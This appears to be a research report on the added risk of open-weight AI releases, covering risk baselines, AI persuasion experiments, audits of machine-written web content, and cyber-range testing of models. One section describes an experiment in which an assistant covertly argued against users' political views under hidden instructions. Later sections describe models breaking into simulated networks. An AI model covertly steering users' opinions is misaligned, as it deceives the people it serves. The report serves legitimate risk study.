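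Open models already on people's disks make a more stable baseline, though an equally capable new model may still add some risk. Williams and colleagues examined a related question, whether a company can weaken its safeguards without raising the risk of misuse when a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They identified three conditions:

- criminals know about the rival's model;
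- they can switch to it easily;
- they gain nothing from using the two models together.

The same conditions apply to a new open release. A little-known model that needs costly hardware may be a weak substitute for a well-known one that runs on a laptop. Williams and colleagues consider the third condition the least likely to hold, because two models with different strengths can do more damage together than either could alone. Accidents are different because, if a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, more people are harmed as more people use it, even if a rival's model gives equally bad advice.

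Companies have not agreed on a baseline. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Amazon's framework considered help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", such as internet search, while Microsoft's explicitly mentioned open-weight models. Meta's test was the most demanding. A model reached the critical level only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model", so a second model with the same dangerous ability might never qualify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave more weight than usual to the comparison with existing open and closed models when it assessed its open-weight gpt-oss models, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after the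 release.

One reasonable argument for comparing a model with its competitors is that if a rival's model already gives criminals everything they need, withholding another one hurts honest users and protects hardly anyone. But Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the comparison includes models that competitors are only expected to release, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to do the same.

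### Many small additions

The main objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that, as Bengio and colleagues note, increases from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each one looks acceptable.

Suppose that AI-assisted crime causes an expected $100 million of damage a year and that each new release adds 5 percent to the current total. The first release raises it to $105 million, the second to about $110 million and the tenth to about $163 million, because each 5 percent also applies to what earlier releases added. After fifteen releases the total would exceed $200 million, even though each developer could truthfully report that its own model had added only 5 percent.

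*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Because the post-AI baseline rises after each release, every model can look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

A developer can also take advantage of the moving baseline. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, observes that a company can pass a test of marginal risk by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. If a rule forbids any release that adds more than 5 percent to the risk, a company can't release a model that adds 20 percent, but it could reach the same level by publishing four versions in turn, each adding about 4.7 percent. The post also points out that the increases from different companies add up. If ten companies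 each add 1 percent a month, the total risk rises by about 10 percent a month and more than triples within a year.

However good the measurements are, an analyst who considers one release at a time cannot detect harm that could be prevented only by withholding several models. In an analogy from Williams and colleagues, a man works in five asbestos mines during his life, and exposure in any two of them is enough to give him a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can correctly say that the man would have died anyway, so the marginal harm from each mine is zero, although the mines together killed him. Courts in some countries hold all the owners liable in such cases. Five open-weight models could be in the same position if any one of them were enough to carry out an attack. Withholding only one would not prevent the attack, but withholding all five would.

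Compounding the increases can also overstate the total. The 63 percent figure assumes that each release adds 5 percent to a world that already contains the earlier ones. If researchers instead compare each of the ten models with the technology of 2023 and find that each adds 5 percent, the models may all be giving criminals the same help. A fraudster needs only one of them, so the total might rise by little more than 5 percent. The newsletter post concedes a similar point about accidents with very powerful AI, where the risks from different developers overlap and are not independent.

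Defences also improve between releases. If each release adds 5 percent to the total risk and defenders then remove 5 percent of the total before the next one, the total after ten releases is slightly lower than at the start. Risk therefore accumulates only when new models add abilities faster than defenders adapt, and that has to be measured for each threat. If every release were compared only with the latest models, nobody would notice defenders falling behind.

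### Fixed baselines and risk budgets

One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. A government could compare every model with the tools available at, say, the end of 2023, and refuse any release that would raise total risk more than 25 percent above that level. In the example, the first four releases would bring the increase to about 22 percent and the fifth to 28 percent, so the government would refuse the fifth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it "bad risk management policy" to judge an open-weight release by how much risk it adds over the previous one.

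A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The fifth developer bears the whole restriction, even though its model adds no larger a percentage than the first one did. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, while a moving one adapts to circumstances but allows "risk creep". A fixed standard also achieves less if another developer would publish an equivalent model anyway. It becomes harder to apply over time too, since researchers would have to estimate how criminals would manage without tools that nearly everyone now uses.

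European transport regulators avoid accumulation in another way. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the principle allows no increase in danger, small increases cannot add up over successive systems. If regulators applied it strictly to open-weight models, it would probably stop many of the more capable ones, unless developers could offset the added danger with improvements in defence.

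A budget for total risk would let risk rise up to a limit. Each release would use up part of the budget, and better defences would restore some of it. *CENTRY* proposes a similar budget, but for the components of a single AI system rather than for successive releases by different companies. Extending it to releases would be much harder, because somebody would have to measure the total risk, track it across companies and countries, and decide who may use the remaining budget. If it went to whoever published first, developers would have a reason to rush. The newsletter post suggests a simpler limit on how fast a developer may add risk, which would at least remove the advantage of taking smaller steps. But ten developers would have to share that limit, which again raises the question of who decides each developer's share.

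Tse and colleagues make the more modest recommendation that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release. This needs no world authority, though a company that reviews its own record has an interest in the result. Their framework also sets fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, but the scrutiny a model receives depends on how it compares with the best closed models of the day. As those improve, a model that would once have needed an outside audit may qualify for a lighter check, even though it is just as dangerous in itself.

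The most practical course is to report two figures for the risk each release adds, one relative to the tools people can use now and one relative to those available on a fixed earlier date. The first estimates how much harm withholding this model would prevent, and the second shows how far total risk has risen since that date. If the first is small and the second is large, blocking a single model would achieve little. A government would do better to strengthen defences or, if the danger were grave enough, to set one rule for all models with the same ability.

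## Damage to public information and how it is measured

An analyst needs to measure the damage to public information before estimating how much a release adds to it. This damage affects the information ecosystem, meaning the sources, channels and habits a society uses to learn what is true and decide whom to believe. No single instrument measures all of the damage, so it helps to split it into four parts.

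| Kind of damage | Instrument | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | Randomized persuasion experiments | Shifts in opinion after contact with a model | Most participants are paid to have the conversation |
| Fabricated content | Audits of web pages with AI detectors | Pages that a model wrote or edited | True text counts as much as false text |
| Polluted search results and reference works | The same detectors, applied to what people look up | Machine-written sites and papers | Newer models escape cheap detectors |
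| Lost trust | Repeated surveys, and experiments on false denials | Answers to questions about trust | Surveys cannot isolate the cause |

### Changed beliefs

In a randomized persuasion experiment, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, randomly choose some of them to talk with a model that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. Because the choice is random, a later difference between the groups is good evidence of the conversation's effect.

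Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across versions of the test, agreement moved by an average of 9.4 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence moved agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

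When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told an open-weight Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The same experiments tested whether extra training could make small open models strongly persuasive. The researchers used two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Fine-tuning both on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no measurable gain. In a second method, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate scoring model picked the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This added 2.3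 points to a baseline of 7.3. The small model rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on closed models. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite show it, because the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, a closed model, which the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. A propagandist would have to collect similar data and either use a closed model for scoring or train an open one. The method also works on closed models, because it needs only their replies, not their weights, though it raised their persuasive effect by just 0.6 points on average.

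Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a conversation with an AI is than a single message. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that neither tailoring them nor letting people reply had much more effect than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was clearly more persuasive. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points further. Smaller experiments can easily miss a difference of that size.

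Both kinds of AI persuasion compare well with ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Views of candidates seem harder to change than views of policies. In American experiments described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation with AI shifted support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

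### Models against expert humans

Advertisements are a weak benchmark, so *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
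|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' own effect varied a little between experiments, so the two columns do not always add up to the same total. During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

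The models won mainly by writing more. Their average reply was 294 words long and began in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The models were also better at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with a model gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 7 pence more.

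### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, participants had already agreed to discuss politics with a model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a closed one. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

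For the next eight weeks, the first group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unaltered assistant. The third group also used an unaltered assistant, but at the end each person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

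Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. The 1-point change was statistically indistinguishable from zero (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive index of three questions, covert argument had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

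One reason was that the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 percent never saw a mention. This rarity does not explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

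The experiment may understate what a determined manipulator could do, because its instructions were restrained and the researchers had not trained the models to persuade. It may also overstate the effect, because few people have firm views on the chosen topic. Participants in the covert group still rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The experiment's design best fits a company that secretly steers its own popular assistant. A propagandist who downloads an open-weight model starts with no users and must find an audience through fake accounts, messages or websites, which the experiment did not test.

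### From one conversation to a whole society

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take account of two steps in persuasion: people must receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments guarantee the first step and measure the second. To estimate an effect on an election, an analyst must put the first step back and allow for time and opposition:

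**Votes changed = voters × share reached × effect × share of the effect that lasts × share left after counter-messages**

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a campaign can get only 2 percent of them, or 200,000 people, to have one open conversation. The 21-point effect of such a conversation would mean that 42,000 of them change sides. Multiplying the effect by all 10 million voters would suggest 2.1 million, but that assumes every voter has the conversation.

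Most of these changes fade. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed their participants five to ten months later and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 percent of the original. At that rate, about 6,300 of the 42,000 would still hold their new view on polling day. If the other side's messages win back half of them, the campaign gains about 3,150 votes, or 0.03 percent of the electorate.

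The 2 percent reach and the half won back are invented, and the other two numbers come from experiments on different issues, so the total is only an illustration. It also depends heavily on timing and reach. The effect fades more slowly at first. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month. If the conversations took place on the eve of the vote, the effect would hardly fade at all, and the gain would rise to 21,000 votes. Reaching 20 percent of voters instead of 2 percent would multiply any of these totals by ten. The number of people a campaign reaches can therefore matter more than how persuasive its model is, but persuasion experiments usually leave it out.

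The limited evidence available suggests that few people currently seek out these conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American users' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of conversations, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01 percent. These figures are shares of conversations, not of people, and they do not measure political messages that voters receive without asking.

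Measurements of AI content in elections are scarcer. Meta said after the 2024 elections that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major votes. That figure excludes AI content the fact-checkers never examined or did not recognise as AI. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to shift election results significantly in the near future. The experiments are consistent with his view so far, though a few thousand votes could decide a very close election.

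### Machine-written pages

Nobody has a reliable way to count falsehoods across the web, so researchers count machine-written text instead. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report that estimated AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, and attributes the report to the European police agency Europol. The actual share is much lower, though estimates of it vary widely.

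*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used only English pages from the same archive. Both included pages of any age. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked at newly published websites, and the marketing company Graphite looked at new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, counting only those where a model wrote most of the text.

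| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language that a model wrote or edited, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with significant signs of AI writing, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, wholly or partly AI-written, mid-2025 | About 35% |
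| Graphite | New English articles written mainly by AI, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |
| He and Govindan | Mostly machine-written sites archived in January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

Much of the variation comes from what each team counted. New pages contain more AI text than old ones, so a study of new articles gives a higher figure than a study of the whole web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the AI share of new articles has stopped rising, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages is growing faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Both can be true, because if half of new articles are machine-written, the AI share of all pages keeps rising as they accumulate.

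But the top two rows differ because the two teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, in different ways. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33 percent, more than three times Pew's figure. The detector gives each text a score, and researchers choose how high the score must be before they call the text machine-written. Pew's setting flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while the other team's setting flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022. A stricter setting wrongly flags less human writing but misses more machine-written text. Pew reported the share of pages flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error.

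A simple version of that correction is:

**True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)**

The false-positive rate is the share of human pages that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written pages that it catches. Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of pages, has a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent and catches 72 percent of machine-written text, as Open Pangram did on one English test. The true share of machine-written pages is then (20 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or about 23 percent. On text in other languages, Open Pangram caught only 36 percent. With that detection rate and the same false-positive rate, a flagged share of 20 percent would imply a true share of 49 percent. An audit that reports only the flagged share can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

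Detection rates also fall as models improve. He and Govindan's method, which uses an open-source detector, worked well on sites made with older models. When they made new sites with nine models released in 2026, the method missed every site written by five of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K3. A commercial detector from Pangram performed far better in a small test, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for theirs. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as minimums.

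Even a perfect detector of AI text could not measure whether the text is true. A plumber who asks a model to describe his services adds to the count of AI text without harming anyone. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence linking the growth of AI text to a fall in factual accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the researchers tested six feared effects and found evidence for only two: pages became more alike in meaning and more cheerful. These results don't prove that accuracy is unharmed, but they are a reason not to treat a rising share of AI text as a rising share of falsehoods.

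### Search results and reference works

A false page does little damage if nobody opens it, so it matters where machine-written pages appear. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. They found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6 percent in the most-linked group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's sites. The share was about 6 percent on American government and university sites. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9 percent of the articles, mostly at small local papers.

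Search engines could steer people away from weak sites or lead them there. He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Microsoft's Bing in 2025. For 44 percent of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Such sites made up 13.6 percent of the sites they classified, and Bing ranked them only slightly lower than other sites. Graphite found that most AI-written articles do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. The two findings are compatible, since a search engine can leave out most machine-written pages and still show some for many questions.

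Some of these sites benefit from a previous owner's reputation. The web address CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. In another case, 18 sites whose advertising income went to the same account had published over 290,000 articles in total, and each site attributed its articles to a single invented author. The usual motive appears to be money. In He and Govindan's sample of the wider web, 80 percent of the mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 60 percent of the others.

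There is less evidence on reference works, and the closest good measurement is of scholarly papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) combines earlier studies and concludes that about 10 percent of papers published in 2024 show signs of AI involvement. Many of their authors may only have asked a model to correct their English. The worrying kind of pollution is invented results or citations that later writers repeat, and counting those requires people to check the papers' claims.

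### Trust, and real evidence dismissed as fake

Pollsters track trust over time by asking a new sample of people the same question every year or so. Gallup has asked Americans since the 1970s how much they trust the news media to report fully, accurately and fairly. The share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" fell from about 70 percent in that decade to about a third in the autumn of 2022. Chatbots cannot have caused most of this decline, because ChatGPT appeared shortly after the 2022 survey. Such surveys can detect a decline but cannot show what caused it, because no comparison group lived through the same years without AI.

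A fall in trust can also be a good thing, because people who stop believing an unreliable website are better informed. A more useful measure than trust is whether people can tell true claims from false ones, and the expert experiments give some cause for concern about this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much participants felt they had been lied to. Velez and colleagues found that people whose assistant had been covertly arguing with them trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs.

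Fabrication can also do damage when nobody believes it. If everyone knows that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can falsely claim that the tape is fake. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the liar's dividend. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it by showing more than 15,000 American adults reports of real scandals, some followed by a false claim that the story was misinformation. The denials won back support when the report was in writing but mostly failed against video, and they did not lower general trust in the media. The tests took place before convincing fake video became common, so the result for video may not last.

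Suspicion can fall on honest people too. Visokay and colleagues report that the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist said that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the researchers wrote. Simon argues that a steady erosion of trust in institutions threatens democracy more than persuasion does. He may be right, but he has not measured it, and nobody yet has a survey that could confirm it.

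### Which measurements can separate open from closed models

Persuasion experiments can separate the effects of open and closed models, because the researchers choose the model. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had people hold one open-ended conversation about basic income with either DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek, the open-weight model, moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, and Claude, the closed one, moved it by 0.82. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the open model was clearly persuasive and showed no sign of being more persuasive than the closed one. The contest with expert humans provides less evidence about open models, since all the AI persuaders in it were closed.

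Those experiments also help set the baseline for marginal risk. The closed models produced arguments for political positions when the researchers instructed them to, so a campaigner who wants a persuasive chatbot does not need open weights to get one. Openness matters more to someone who runs thousands of fake accounts and expects the developer of a closed model to detect and ban those accounts. An experiment that pays people to talk with a single chatbot cannot measure that advantage.

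Audits of web pages cannot separate the text of open models from that of closed ones, because a detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text, not which machine. Its errors could easily mislead anyone who tried to guess. He and Govindan's method detected most of the sites written by three open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, but none of those written by four of the newest closed models. They made only seven sites with each model, but if the pattern holds, open models would appear to write more of the web than they do because their text is easier to detect. The figures for search results and scholarly papers have the same problem.

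Surveys of public trust are even less useful for linking harm to a particular model. People who have lost trust in online videos do not know which model made the fakes, and many will have lost trust without seeing a fake.

Researchers could run the same campaign on two similar groups of consenting people, using an open-weight model with its refusals trained away for one group and a closed model with working safeguards for the other. The difference in cost per changed mind would estimate what open weights add. Until someone runs such a test, changed beliefs are the only part of the damage with a usable comparison between open and closed models, and that comparison gives no sign that open weights make an individual conversation more persuasive.

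## The ability to attack networks and infrastructure

Researchers can compare open and closed models more directly in computer security than in persuasion, because an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails, and testers can run the same test on any model. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was breaking into simulated company networks about as often as a closed model that Anthropic released in June. It is harder to tell how closely the simulated networks resemble those of real electricity companies or hospitals, and whether defenders can make good use of the months before an open model catches up.

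### When a cyberattack harms infrastructure

A cyberattack harms infrastructure when it interrupts a service that many people depend on, for longer than they can easily wait. Stealing an electricity company's customer records is a serious crime, but it doesn't harm infrastructure in this sense because it doesn't interrupt the power supply. An attacker can stop a service without touching industrial machinery. In May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel.

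Three attacks from before the arrival of capable AI models give a sense of scale.

| Attack | Who lost service | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian electricity distributors, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | No agreed figure |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Drivers and businesses in several US states | Five days until the restart | A $4.4 million ransom, plus losses from the shortage |
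| NotPetya, June 2017 | Banks, ports, hospitals and companies in Ukraine and abroad | Days to weeks | About $10 billion, by a White House estimate |

Multiplying the number of customers affected by the hours they were without power gives a rough measure of a blackout's size. The Ukrainian attack comes to at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A three-day blackout in a city with 500,000 customers would be 36 million, about 27 times as much. The ranking by cost is different. Of the three, only NotPetya clearly exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's laws. This malicious software started in Ukraine and spread through the networks of international companies, and it cost that much because it hit so many organisations at once.

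People carried out all three attacks without modern AI, so such attacks belong in the baseline. The intruders in Ukraine were skilled and spent months preparing. The question for open weights is whether a model would let fewer or less skilled people do similar damage.

### What the tests measure

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its simplest tests are narrow skill tasks, often called capture-the-flag, in which a model must find a weakness in a small computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to expert tasks, which suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, succeeded in 73 percent of its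 attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and uses these estimates to calculate the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by so much that the tasks could hardly measure them. The longest task takes a person 12 hours.

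Exploit-development benchmarks test a skill closer to a real attack. The model receives a description of a known flaw in real software and must write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the scoring as a ladder of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code on the target. Models earn partial credit, so a model can get a respectable score without completing a single exploit.

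An attacker who has no description of a flaw needs two different skills: discovering the flaw and writing an exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research group, found no public benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It also cited a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. An open model may therefore lag far behind at writing exploits but much less at finding flaws.

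A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. It is a simulated network in which the model starts with access to one part and must carry out the rest of an attack by itself. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Testers record how far the model gets on average and how often it finishes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

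Cooling Tower is AISI's range for industrial control, the computing that runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. It comes closer than the other ranges to an attack on power or water. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability with industrial systems. A newer version of the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

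AISI built a route to the target into these earlier ranges but not into Zero Energy, its hardest range, so a model that beats Zero Energy has found a way in that the designers did not intend. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had passed a security review. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

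### How testers compute the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To compute it, testers give an open model and a series of older closed models the same tasks, find the most capable closed model that the open one equals, and subtract the dates:

**Lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches**

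AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated the lag for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI had released in June. On 70 skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

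The lag had probably shortened, though the two estimates overlap and AISI's July figures rest on only two open models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the skill tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated network known as a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for hacking when it came out, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that test. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has fewer of them than skill tasks, and because a model may get stuck on one through poor long-term planning as well as poor hacking.

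Moonshot sometimes offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights. The relevant date for misuse is when the weights come out.

The gap in ability between open models and the best models can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, an open model four months behind can handle tasks about 55 percent as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 percent as long. If the doubling time shortened to three months, those figures would fall to about 40 and 20 percent.

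The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a scale that measures the gap in ability directly. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. This lets it place models on one scale even when they did not all take the same tests. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

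**Ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)**

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1. Each 200 points multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so a model 200 points higher has a 76 percent chance. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance, and one 800 points higher has odds of 100 to 1, or 99 percent. A given lead changes the chance of success most when the task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

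An older result shows how large these differences can be. In November 2025, CAISI tested the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, on the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. It solved 40 percent, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. The odds are 0.67 and 2.8, a ratio of about 4.2, which would put GPT-5 about 250 points ahead if all the tasks were equally hard. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5 percent, more than Kimi K2 Thinking.

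### Results from July to December 2026

The next table gives the main results for open-weight models, each beside the closed models that the testers or reporters used for comparison.

| Open-weight model | Test | Its result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | ExploitBench | 24% | 76.2% on average for the top US models |
| Kimi K3 (July) | ExploitBench | 32% | The same |
| Kimi K3 | Full exploits on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
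| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Finished 1 of 10 | Best two finished 6 and 7 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Irregular's attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Doing Life | Finished 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A harder version of Doing Life | Finished once | Claude Mythos 5: never |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Zero Energy | Never finished | Claude Mythos 5: never; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

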